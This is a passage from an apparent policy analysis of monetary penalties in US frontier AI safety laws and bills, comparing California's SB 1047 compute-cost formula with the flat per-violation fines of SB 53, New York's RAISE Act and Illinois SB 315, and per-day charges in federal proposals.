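The bill did not cover models whose training compute cost $100 million or less. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the smaller model would no longer have been covered once the price fell to $1.44 an hour. The maximum fine for a newly trained model would therefore usually have been either zero or more than $10 million. The formula had no upper limit, so a $5 billion training run would have meant maximum fines of $500 million and $1.5 billion.

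The maximum fine is harder to work out for fine-tuned models, which are trained models that have been trained further on new data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The penalty clause refers only to computing power "used to train the covered model", which could mean the fine-tuning alone or the original training as well. If only the fine-tuning counts, the company's maximum fine for a first violation starts at about $1 million. If the original training counts too, a company that spent $11 million fine-tuning a $694 million model could be fined up to $70.5 million, more than six times what it spent.

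### The case for using compute cost

A developer pays for training before it earns anything from the model. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and has no products yet. It trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, neglects its security, and thieves steal the weights. Under SB 1047, the laboratory could have been liable for up to $69 million. A fine calculated purely as a percentage of its revenue would be zero, and a law with a revenue threshold wouldn't apply to it.

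Basing fines on the cost of training compute suited the bill because its duties began before a model could bring in any revenue. Developers had to have their cybersecurity, shutdown capability and safety protocol ready before they started training.

Compute cost also reflects the size of the project better than the size of the company. If a phone manufacturer with $300 billion in sales and a specialist laboratory with $1 billion train equally large models, they face the same maximum fine. Moving revenue between subsidiaries does not change that maximum. The bill also tried to stop companies from using an empty subsidiary to avoid paying. A court could have held all affiliated companies liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and this would have frustrated recovery of the fine.

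The best argument for basing fines on compute cost is that it may roughly track both the harm from a violation and the company's gain from it, which a legislature cannot observe directly. The Assembly committee said the bill was based on the idea that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute. If that is right, a larger training run means more potential harm. The gain from breaking the law probably also rises with training cost, since a company that has spent $694 million on a model loses more from each week of delay than one that has spent $139 million.

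If a developer has a 20% chance of having to pay, a maximum fine of 10% of training cost deters violations that gain it less than 2% of that cost, or $13.9 million for the $694 million model. Such a fine would deter the developer from skipping a $5 million safety test, while a flat $1 million fine would not.

The harm condition weakens this result considerably. Suppose 5% of skipped tests lead to harm or an imminent threat, and the state proves its case in 80% of those. The developer then has a 4% chance of paying the fine, so the fine deters only violations that gain it less than $2.8 million. Skipping the $5 million test becomes profitable again for a first violation. For a subsequent violation, the 30% maximum deters violations that gain the developer up to $8.3 million. On these assumptions, the August amendment weakened the fine more than halving the percentages would have.

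The legislature did have a reason for the amendment. Under the July text, the developer of the $694 million model could have faced a fine of up to $69 million for filing its compliance statement a day late. A judge probably wouldn't have imposed that, but a cautious company might still have delayed useful work to avoid the risk. The legislature could have solved the problem with a modest fixed fine for late paperwork, as it did for cloud companies, but it instead left developers with no such fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

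The formula would have discouraged developers from using computing power only as much as a tiny tax would. An extra dollar of training compute would have raised the maximum fine for a first violation by ten cents. With a 4% chance of having to pay, that would have added less than half a cent to the expected cost.

### Where compute cost goes wrong as a measure

The maximum fine did not vary with the harm. It was $69 million for a violation involving the $694 million model that caused $20,000 of property damage, but $13.9 million for a violation involving the $139 million model that led to a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. A judge could have set a small fine in the first case, but could not have exceeded the maximum in the second. The attorney general could also have sought damages and punitive damages, so the fine was not the only way to make a developer pay for a disaster.

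Compute cost is also an imperfect measure of what a developer gains from a violation. A false statement that wins a $100 million contract is worth the same to the company whether its model cost $139 million or $694 million to train, but the maximum fine is five times as large for the more expensive model.

Past spending also does not show what a company can pay now. A start-up that raises $150 million and spends $139 million of it on training has $11 million left, which is less than its maximum fine for a first violation. The laboratory with $5 billion from investors does not have this problem. The formula therefore works best against companies with plenty of money left after training.

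Falling compute prices lower the maximum fine for later models without making those models any safer. The formula used prices at the time of training, so a developer couldn't reduce an old model's maximum by waiting for cheaper chips. But a company that trained an identical model later, at half the price, would have faced half the maximum. Better training methods have the same effect. If a later developer could match the $694 million model with a fifth of the operations, its run would cost $139 million at the old price and $69 million at half that price. At $69 million, the model would fall below the bill's $100 million cost requirement and would not be covered, even though it was as capable as the earlier one. California's Government Operations Agency had to update the number of operations in the definition each year from 2027, but it could not lower the cost requirement.

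### Which computing counts

The bill's definitions did not specify which computing was "used to train" a model. This omission matters more when a developer splits its computing across several stages of training. Developers often follow the first stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Suppose each stage takes 2 × 10^26 operations and costs $278 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $55.6 million if both stages count and $27.8 million if only one does.

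A court would probably have counted both, since developers normally think of both as training. But a defendant could have pointed out that the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting an already trained model. New York's later law avoids this argument for its compute threshold by explicitly counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The June change made experiments harder to include. A developer may train dozens of small models to find the best design for a large one, and may abandon some large training runs halfway. None of that computing trains the final model in the ordinary sense, even though the developer could not have built the model without it.

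Distillation, which uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run, is a more serious gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and keeps it inside the company, then trains a small model on its answers with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it. The small model's own training costs $69 million, so it would not have been a covered model. It does not seem to have been a "covered model derivative" either, because that term meant a copy of a covered model, with or without changes. If the small model caused harm, the attorney general would have had to trace the harm to a violation involving the large one.

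The base would also have excluded the compute a developer uses to run a finished model. Some models perform much better when given more computing time for each answer, so a company could make a system more capable this way without raising the maximum fine.

A violation could also happen during training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations but has to stop at 1.5 × 10^26 because the model has become an imminent threat. The computing used so far cost $208 million, so the maximum fine is $20.8 million instead of the $69 million that would have applied after the full run. The state would want the developer to stop early, so the lower maximum might be an advantage here.

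### Putting a price on the computing

Even if everyone agreed on which computing counts, its price could still have been disputed. To determine whether the bill covered a model, the developer made a reasonable assessment of the training cost using prices at the start of training. The fine instead used prices "at the time of training", and the clause did not leave the assessment to the developer. Prices can change substantially during a run of several months. The run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 347 million chip-hours. If the price falls from $2.40 to $1.60 an hour during training, the run costs $833 million at the opening price and $556 million at the closing price, so the maximum fine for a first violation is between $56 million and $83 million.

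Cloud compute has no single market price. A customer that reserves thousands of chips for a year usually pays less per hour for each chip than one that rents a few for an afternoon, and newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time. A court would have had to choose which prices to average.

A court would also have had to decide whether to base the maximum fine on the hours a developer actually used or the hours its training would typically take. The bill measured computing power in operations when it defined a covered model, but cloud companies charge by the hour. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 operations on the same kind of chip, but one completes only half as many operations per hour. If the court converts operations into hours at a typical rate, both developers have the same maximum fine. If it counts actual hours, the less efficient developer's maximum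 is twice as high. A typical rate seems fairer, since wasted computing does not make a model more dangerous, but the bill did not specify one.

All of this depends on information the developer holds. The bill's minimum contents for a compliance statement did not include the amount of training compute. The attorney general would have had to obtain it during an investigation or lawsuit, from a company with a clear reason to give a low figure. Reporting 4 × 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^26 would have cut the maximum fine for a first violation by $13.9 million.

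If a developer rented its chips, the state could also have used the supplier's records. The bill required cluster operators to keep records of their customer checks for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request, and a cloud company's invoices would show the number of hours. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no such supplier, but an expert could still check its figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. A company might also want to keep the figure secret from competitors, because it reveals how much the company is investing and how efficiently it trains.

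These measurement problems probably don't rule out the formula. It set only a maximum fine, so a 20% error in the compute cost would rarely change the outcome if judges usually imposed much smaller fines. The error would matter most after a serious violation, when the attorney general might ask for the full amount. A legislature could remove much of the uncertainty by listing the stages of training that count and publishing an official compute price each year. The mismatch between what a model costs to train and what it can do would be harder to fix.

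### What supporters and opponents made of the fine

The arguments in the committee analyses are mostly about the bill's duties and hardly about the size of the fine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the Senate committee that legislation needed "real teeth", but didn't say how large a fine that required. A coalition of industry associations objected that developers couldn't possibly make the required safety determinations before training, and that the standards they had to follow were too vague.

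The California Chamber of Commerce raised an objection that bore indirectly on the fine, arguing that the bill might hold developers liable for uses of their models they could not control. The August amendment partly addressed this. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer's own violation caused the harm or posed the threat, not merely that somebody had used the model to do damage.

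People argued more about when the state could impose the fine than about its size. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the August amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying he believed the amendments addressed the "core concerns" of the AI developer Anthropic and many others in the industry. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that the changes annoyed some experts, who saw them as a concession to large technology companies. The critics had a point about deterrence, because the harm condition makes a fine much less likely.

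In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected to using a model's cost and size to decide whether to regulate it, because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He agreed that bad actors should face severe consequences, but he did not mention the percentages or how the bill calculated the fine. His objection to the bill's coverage also applies to the fine. If a cheap model can do as much damage as an expensive one, a fine based on training cost will be too low for it.

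New York's original RAISE Act set fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, roughly the maximums that California's SB 1047 would have set for a newly trained model that had only just met its cost requirement, though the match may be a coincidence. New York's attorney general would not have had to work out the cost of any computing to calculate the maximums.

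## Flat maximum fines per violation

In 2025, Scott Wiener replaced the compute formula with a fixed maximum fine in his new bill, SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws that followed also cap fines at fixed sums.

### What the penalty clauses cover

SB 53's penalty clause is two sentences long. In the text that Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer can owe a fine for any of four failures:

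- failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the law requires
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The framework a developer publishes has to be "compliant", so a developer can break the law by leaving out a required topic as well as by publishing nothing. The fine is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations.

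The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act lists the same four failures in almost the same words. The main difference is that the maximum fine rises from $1 million for "a first violation" to $3 million for each "subsequent violation".

Illinois has the same two steps. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds a fifth failure, which is not having an independent auditor check the developer's compliance. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A developer with no framework in 2027 could therefore owe a fine in New York and California but not in Illinois.

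Some duties don't appear in these lists. A developer that redacts a published document in California or New York must keep the full version for five years, but none of the four failures obviously covers destroying it. Illinois bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but its penalty clause doesn't mention retaliation. A missed annual review of the framework is probably also outside the lists, unless the framework promises a review, since missing it would then violate the framework.

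The three legislatures left the amount almost entirely to the courts. None of the clauses defines severity, lists factors for weighing it or sets a minimum fine, so a judge could order a developer to pay $1,000 or $900,000 for the same late report without contradicting the text. The Illinois wording is slightly looser because it ties the fine for a first violation to severity but sets the $3 million maximum for later ones in a separate sentence that doesn't mention severity. A court would probably apply severity to both, since nothing suggests that the legislature wanted repeat fines to depend on something else.

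### How California arrived at $1 million

California legislators considered telling judges how to measure severity. In early July 2025, the draft of SB 53 still left the fine amounts blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, called the penalty provisions vague and reported that Wiener had agreed to replace them with a tiered system. The tiers depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

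| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in the July 2025 amendments | Maximum in SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without material risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and with material risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

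A developer in the lowest tier would also have had 30 days after notice from the attorney general to fix a first violation. If the violation was a late document, publishing it within that time would have cancelled the fine.

By September Wiener had replaced the tiers with the single $1 million maximum, and he read this out to legislators in a list of changes at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes also included an exception for statements made in good faith and the removal of independent audits. The committee described the resulting penalty as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

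The flat $1 million maximum was more lenient only for developers that knowingly created a serious danger more than once, which had faced a maximum of $10 million. For a developer that published a report late by mistake, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the 30-day grace period disappeared.

In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "excessive". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The text did allow such a fine, though an attorney general is unlikely to ask for the maximum over a clerical mistake. Oddly, an amendment meant to satisfy opponents removed the part of the clause that protected companies from such fines.

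The committee's analysis doesn't explain why the tiers were removed. One plausible reason is that a single maximum is much easier to enforce. Under the July amendments, an attorney general who wanted more than $10,000 would have had to prove either what the company knew or that its violation had created a material risk. Both are hard to prove for something like a missing test result. Under the enacted clause, the state has to prove only the violation and then argue about the amount.

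The change may also affect how judges read "severity". A developer could argue that the legislature deliberately removed knowledge from the clause, so a knowing violation should be fined no more than an accidental one that did the same damage. The attorney general could reply that the legislature only replaced a rigid list with a word broad enough to cover both knowledge and danger. The reply seems stronger, because most people would call a deliberate lie about a dangerous model more severe than an honest mistake, but the July version would have settled the question.

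Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter to the legislature, it argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, so that competition would not push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The letter mentions "monetary penalties" for developers that break their public commitments, but the passages the committee quotes don't discuss how large they should be. A company that already publishes the required documents has little to fear from the fine, and may gain if the fine makes a rival publish them too.

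The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Its maximum fine was one-fourteenth of the maximum SB 1047 would have set for a first violation involving a $140 million model.

### How New York and Illinois arrived at $1 million and $3 million

New York's legislature started with much higher fines in the original RAISE Act, at $10 million and $30 million, plus $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower provisions. The lower figures were negotiated with Governor Hochul. The Assembly passed the amendment containing them on 11 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

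In the amended act's findings, the legislature explains why it wants developers to disclose their safety practices, but not why it cut the fines to a tenth of the original ones. The negotiators most likely copied California, though this is an inference from the dates and the wording. California's SB 53 was already law when Hochul and the legislative leaders reached their deal in December. The amended penalty clause follows California's almost word for word, and the maximum for a first violation is the same. The $3 million maximum for later violations has no counterpart in California, but it keeps the one-to-three ratio of New York's original bill.

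Illinois then adopted New York's amounts in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. CBS News reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected to the compulsory audits after the bill became law.

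Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul, who will have to collect the fines, said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning step (quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*). He allowed that $3 million might be too little for a large company, while the trade groups in California thought $1 million was too much for a small mistake. Both could be right, because a single maximum has to cover every kind of violation.

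### The case for a fixed sum

A company can work out its worst case in advance. For example, a large developer operating in California, New York and Illinois in 2028 might have no framework, fail to report one incident and make one forbidden statement. If a court in each state counted three violations, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, where the second and third violations carry the higher amount. The total would be $17 million. The states could probably all fine the company for the same conduct, because the duties in the New York and Illinois acts are cumulative with those under other laws. A court might count the violations differently, but the company would still know the maximum for each one.

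Fixed sums also avoid the disputes over training stages and chip prices that were likely under SB 1047. Under the three state laws, the attorney general has to show that the developer's revenue was above $500 million, which is obvious for most large developers. The maximum fine does not otherwise depend on the company's finances.

A flat maximum fine suits duties that cost every company roughly the same. Writing a transparency report, for example, doesn't take forty times as much staff time at a developer forty times larger.

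Illinois's audit duty shows how the two steps could work. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. A missing audit is easy to spot, because the developer must post a summary and send it to the state. A developer that skips the audit in the first year saves $2 million and pays at most $1 million in fines. If it skips the second year's audit, it saves another $2 million but pays up to $3 million, enough to cancel the first year's gain. At the maximum fines, the cheapest plan is to skip only the first audit. But a developer that skips an audit also has no summary to publish, and if a court treated that as a second violation, the first year's fines could reach $4 million, more than the audit would have cost.

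The example assumes that the developer only wants to save the auditor's fee. A company that skips an audit because it would reveal a serious breach may gain far more than $2 million.

A flat maximum fine is poorly suited to breaches of a developer's own framework. A developer can promise weeks of testing, expensive security or a delay in releasing a dangerous model, and the cost of keeping such promises varies enormously between companies. The three legislatures nonetheless set the same maximum fine for breaking these promises as for a late document.

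It is harder to say whether fixed sums are easier to pass. All three laws that passed use them, and the governor vetoed the one bill that used a percentage. However, Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 were about which models it covered, and SB 53 dropped the requirements for safety testing and shutdown capability along with the compute formula. New York is a better test because its fines were fixed from the beginning, and negotiators still cut them by 90%. This suggests that small fines are easier to pass than large ones, but it is little evidence of whether a small percentage would have been any harder to pass than a small fixed sum.

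### What happens as developers grow

A flat fine is a smaller share of revenue for a larger developer. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

The fine's shrinking share of revenue matters when the gain from a violation grows with the company, as it does when testing delays a release. Suppose a developer's framework requires a final round of testing before each release, and each day of testing costs the company 10% of a day's revenue. That is about $137,000 a day at $500 million in annual revenue and $5.5 million a day at $20 billion. If the state is certain to discover a skipped test and a court imposes the full $1 million, the fine is enough to make the smaller company wait about a week for testing, but the larger one only a little over four hours.

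A maximum fine that was adequate when the legislature set it might no longer deter the same developer a few years later if the company has grown quickly, even though no one decided to weaken the law.

Inflation has a similar but much smaller effect. Some laws index their dollar amounts, so that they rise automatically with a measure of consumer prices. If prices rise by 3% a year, an indexed maximum of $1 million becomes about $1.34 million after ten years. Without indexing, it stays at $1 million, which by then is worth about $744,000 in today's dollars.

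None of the three penalty clauses provides for indexing. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions, including that of a large frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the fine. To raise the maximum, the legislature would have to amend the law.

Indexing the fine to inflation would be worthwhile, mostly because it has no downside and legislators wouldn't have to revisit the amount. But it wouldn't solve the larger problem of company growth. Ten years of 3% inflation reduce the fine's real value by about a quarter, while growth in a company's revenue from $500 million to $20 billion reduces the fine as a share of revenue by 97.5%.

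### Whether other consequences make up the difference

Defenders of a low maximum can reply that a violator faces more than the fine. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, a court might order the company to comply, and publicity from a lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

California has no higher maximum for repeat violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum to $3 million, but the larger developer in the testing example has forty times the revenue of the smaller one. A $3 million fine would make the larger company wait about thirteen hours instead of four.

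How much the step adds also depends on what "subsequent" means, which neither act defines. If a developer breaks the law five times before the attorney general sues, the maximum is $13 million if every violation after the first counts as subsequent. If a violation counts as subsequent only when it follows a court judgment, the maximum is $5 million, and the company can keep breaking the law at the lower rate until the first case ends. The plain wording favours the higher figure, because the acts refer to a first violation, not a first judgment. A developer could still argue that it deserves a warning before the penalty triples.

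It is also unclear whether the later violation has to resemble the earlier one. In California's abandoned July version, the $10 million maximum applied to a "subsequent such violation", so a developer would have had to commit another knowing and dangerous violation to face it. New York and Illinois left out "such", and neither clause limits how far back a court can look. A developer that made a false statement in 2028 might therefore face the higher maximum for a late report in 2035, though the fine would presumably be small because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

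An injunction would be more useful than a repeat fine against a company that refuses to publish its framework. But the penalty clauses in the three state laws, unlike SB 1047's, provide only for fines. An attorney general may be able to get an injunction under a more general statute, and the New York and Illinois acts leave existing remedies in place. The availability of injunctions can therefore justify the low maximum only if a judge agrees that other laws apply.

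New York and Illinois make it unlawful for a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than the maximum for one late document. The penalty is low even though the requirement itself seems close to a licence.

Publicity is the most promising of the three additions. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a developer that reports an incident can expect some confidentiality, while one that hides it risks a public lawsuit. This gives developers a reason, independent of the $1 million maximum fine, to report incidents. A lawsuit may also do more damage to a larger developer, which has more customers to lose.

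Publicity probably works best as a punishment for violations that the public would understand and care about, such as lying about a dangerous model. Few customers will leave because a company filed a quarterly risk summary late. Publicity also can't punish a violation that nobody discovers, and neither can a fine. A company that doesn't sell to the public, or whose customers have no good alternative, may lose very little. How much customers and investors punish companies in practice is an empirical question, and the legislatures didn't include an estimate in the law.

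Illinois also puts the fines collected under its act into a fund of the attorney general's office, which could make the office a little more willing to take on an expensive case. If the chance that a violator pays rose from 20% to 30% as a result, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $200,000 to $300,000 without any change to the maximum. That is still small for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

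## Counting violations and charging by the day

The state maximums of $1 million and $3 million apply to each violation, so the most a company can owe depends on how a court counts violations. The penalty clause in California's SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, caps the fine "per violation" without defining a violation. The amended RAISE Act's penalty section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), has no definition either, and neither clause mentions days.

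Suppose a large developer deploys three frontier models in 2028 and leaves its safety framework unpublished for 30 days. A lawyer could count one violation for the missing document, three for the models it should have covered, 30 for the days it was missing, or 90 by counting each model separately on each day. The table gives the maximum fine for each count, assuming that in New York and Illinois every violation after the first carries the higher amount.

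| What the court counts | Violations | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing document | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |
| Each model on each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

The choice of unit changes the maximum far more than tripling the fine for repeat violations does.

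### What the state laws allow

In all three states, the most natural reading is that failing to publish a framework counts as one violation. A developer owes the fine when it "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", and a large developer writes a single framework for all its frontier models. If it deploys three models without publishing a framework, it has still failed to publish only one document.

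The models could also add violations through their transparency reports. A developer must publish one for each new model. In New York, a large developer's report must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer with no framework has no such assessments to summarize, so the state could argue that all three reports are incomplete. With the missing framework, that makes four violations and a maximum of $10 million. The developer could reply that it had nothing to leave out, though a judge may be reluctant to let one violation excuse the other three.

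Counting each day as a separate violation is harder to defend. In the section after its penalty clause, New York's act charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar daily charge. When legislators charge by the day in one section and not in another, judges usually assume they did so deliberately. Daily counting would also produce strange results in New York. The second day would be a "subsequent violation", so a developer that published its framework two days late would face up to $4 million.

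The state's best argument for counting days is that the developer is failing to publish on the thirtieth day as much as on the first. If a single fine covered the whole failure, a company could pay $1 million and never publish. But a court could prevent that without counting days by treating a failure that continues after the first judgment as a new violation. If each lawsuit took a year, a developer in New York would then owe up to $1 million for the first year and up to $3 million for each later year.

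Nothing in the three laws supports multiplying days by models, so the figure of 90 is mostly useful as a warning about loose drafting.

The number of violations is less clear when a developer breaks its own framework. Suppose the framework promises a monthly security test of each model, and the company skips the tests on three models for a year. The clause applies when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the company could argue that it failed to comply once, for a maximum penalty of $1 million in either California or New York. The state could argue for 36 violations, one for each skipped test, which would raise the maximum to $36 million in California and $106 million in New York. The state's reading seems better, since each test was a separate chance to find a problem, but it exposes companies to larger penalties for promising more frequent tests. If the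 framework had promised one test of each model a year, the same company would face three violations.

New York may be able to settle some of this before a case reaches court. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", a power that California's law does not give its agency. The department could at least specify when a document becomes late and which documents count separately. It is less certain that a judge would accept the department's definition of a violation in a suit brought by the attorney general.

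### How courts have counted under other laws

No court appears to have counted violations under SB 53 yet. Judges have had to count them under older laws that are just as vague about what a single violation is, and two cases from California and Illinois show how large the totals can become.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California's attorney general had sued over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the company sold without properly disclosing the risks. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, but neither defines a violation. The trial judge counted deceptive communications as violations, including brochures and the instructions packed with the devices. He found about 275,000 violations under the two laws and fined the company $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million.

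The Court of Appeal accepted this way of counting. California courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, looking at the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the company repeated the conduct. But the court reduced the penalty to $302 million by removing roughly 33,600 violations for conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

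The case suggests that a California judge applying SB 53 would not feel bound to treat a single campaign as a single violation. Suppose a developer falsely claims in a transparency report that a model passed its safety tests, then repeats the claim in separate letters to 40 business customers. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a court could reasonably find 41 of them, for a maximum penalty of $41 million.

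The comparison becomes much weaker if the state wants to count each reader as a violation. A legislature can let courts count hundreds of thousands of violations when each carries a penalty of at most $2,500. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, 400 times as high. At that rate, the violations that the Court of Appeal upheld against Johnson & Johnson would have come to about $242 billion. A maximum that large makes sense only if legislators expected a handful of violations. Counting readers also cannot work when a developer has failed to publish a framework, because there is nothing to read.

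California's attorney general might still be able to seek penalties based on the number of readers by suing under the consumer laws. If a developer's false safety claim also misled its customers, the state could seek up to $2,500 for each deceptive communication. For 100,000 customer emails, that would be up to $250 million under one of the two laws, far more than SB 53 would probably allow for the same claim.

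In the private lawsuit *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that a company violates the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act every time it scans a fingerprint without consent, not only the first time. White Castle, a restaurant chain, had workers scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers, and a manager sued. The Act allows people to recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

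White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion. The majority answered that the statute's wording was clear, that a trial court could award less, and that the legislature should address any excessive damages. In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation, and that person can recover only once. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

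*Cothron* suggests that Illinois judges will follow the literal wording of a penalty clause even when the total looks absurd. A literal reading of SB 315 probably helps the developer. Each fingerprint scan in *Cothron* was a separate act under the privacy law, but a developer that never publishes its framework hasn't repeated any act. A literal reading would hurt a developer that files the same misleading statement every quarter, because each filing is a separate act.

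The danger that led Illinois to amend the privacy law is also smaller here. Thousands of workers could sue White Castle, and each had a reason to claim as many violations as possible. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 315, and an official who asked for $268 million over a month's delay would have to defend that figure in public. Even so, the legislature surprisingly didn't define what counts as one violation in SB 315, less than two years after fixing the same problem in the privacy law.

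### Bills that charge by the day

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and states that "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation". The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, repeats that sentence in three places.

The first clause covers the Act's transparency and reporting duties. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, it applies to any violation of the section, including a missed annual review or the destruction of redacted material, whereas the state laws list particular failures. The second covers the largest developers' dealings with their outside assessors. For example, a developer has 14 days to tell its assessor in writing how it will act on each report, and would risk $1 million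 for every day it is late. Neither clause mentions severity, the only factor the state laws give judges for setting a fine below the maximum.

The fine starts to accumulate once the reporting deadline passes. Suppose a developer learns of a critical safety incident and reports it 20 days later. The June draft allowed 15 days, so the report would be five days late and the maximum fine would be $5 million. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, so the same report would be 17 days late and the maximum would be $17 million. Congress could therefore more than triple the maximum fine for the same delay by shortening the deadline, without changing the penalty clause.

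The third clause sets the $10 million maximum for violating an emergency order, and again each day counts as a separate violation. A provisional order can last 45 days and a final order 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce has to renew it. A company that ignored both for their full terms would face up to $1.35 billion in civil fines. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helps to defy it, and it extends to models the company makes by modifying the restricted one. A court could not reconsider whether a final order was valid when deciding the fine, so a developer that thinks an order is mistaken has to challenge it separately and obey in the meantime. People who willfully defy an order face up to ten years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the rule that counts each day separately applies only to the civil fine.

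The FRONTIER Act would charge much less for failing to register. A large developer without a current disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's charge for the same failure. Both are fixed amounts, not maximums. New York's charge follows notice and a hearing, so it is unclear whether the days before the notice count.

RAISE Act 2.0 (Senate bill S10731), the proposal to amend New York's law, would also charge by the day, but it would count all the days as one violation. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, at $3 million a day. A first violation of the same length would cost up to $30 million. If the bill instead followed the federal wording and made each day a separate violation, the higher rate would start on the second day, and the first 30 days would cost up to $88 million.

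Another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set a minimum daily fine. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. A company that refused, or deployed a model without complying, would owe "not less than $1 million per day", as reported in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The article describes that amount as high enough to hurt even the largest companies and to stop them from treating fines as a cost of doing business. Whether it would do so depends on what the model earns. If the model earns $5 million in profit a day, the company could pay the minimum and keep $4 million. The fine would deter that company only if a court set it well above the minimum.

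The table shows what 30 days would cost under each of these provisions.

| Law or bill | Violation | Fine for each day | Fine for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Breach of a transparency or reporting duty | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Breach of a transparency, reporting or assessment duty | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act | No current registration | $10,000 | $300,000 |
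| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | Up to $300 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Later violation | Up to $3 million | Up to $90 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Refusing testing, or deploying without complying | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | No current disclosure statement | $1,000 | $30,000 |

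### Whether a daily charge is also a cap

The Future of Privacy Forum suggested in June that the federal draft might be less strict than the state laws, even though it charges by the day. It argued that the draft limits the fine for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The state laws have no clear limit of that kind, so a state might be able to claim several violations on the same day.

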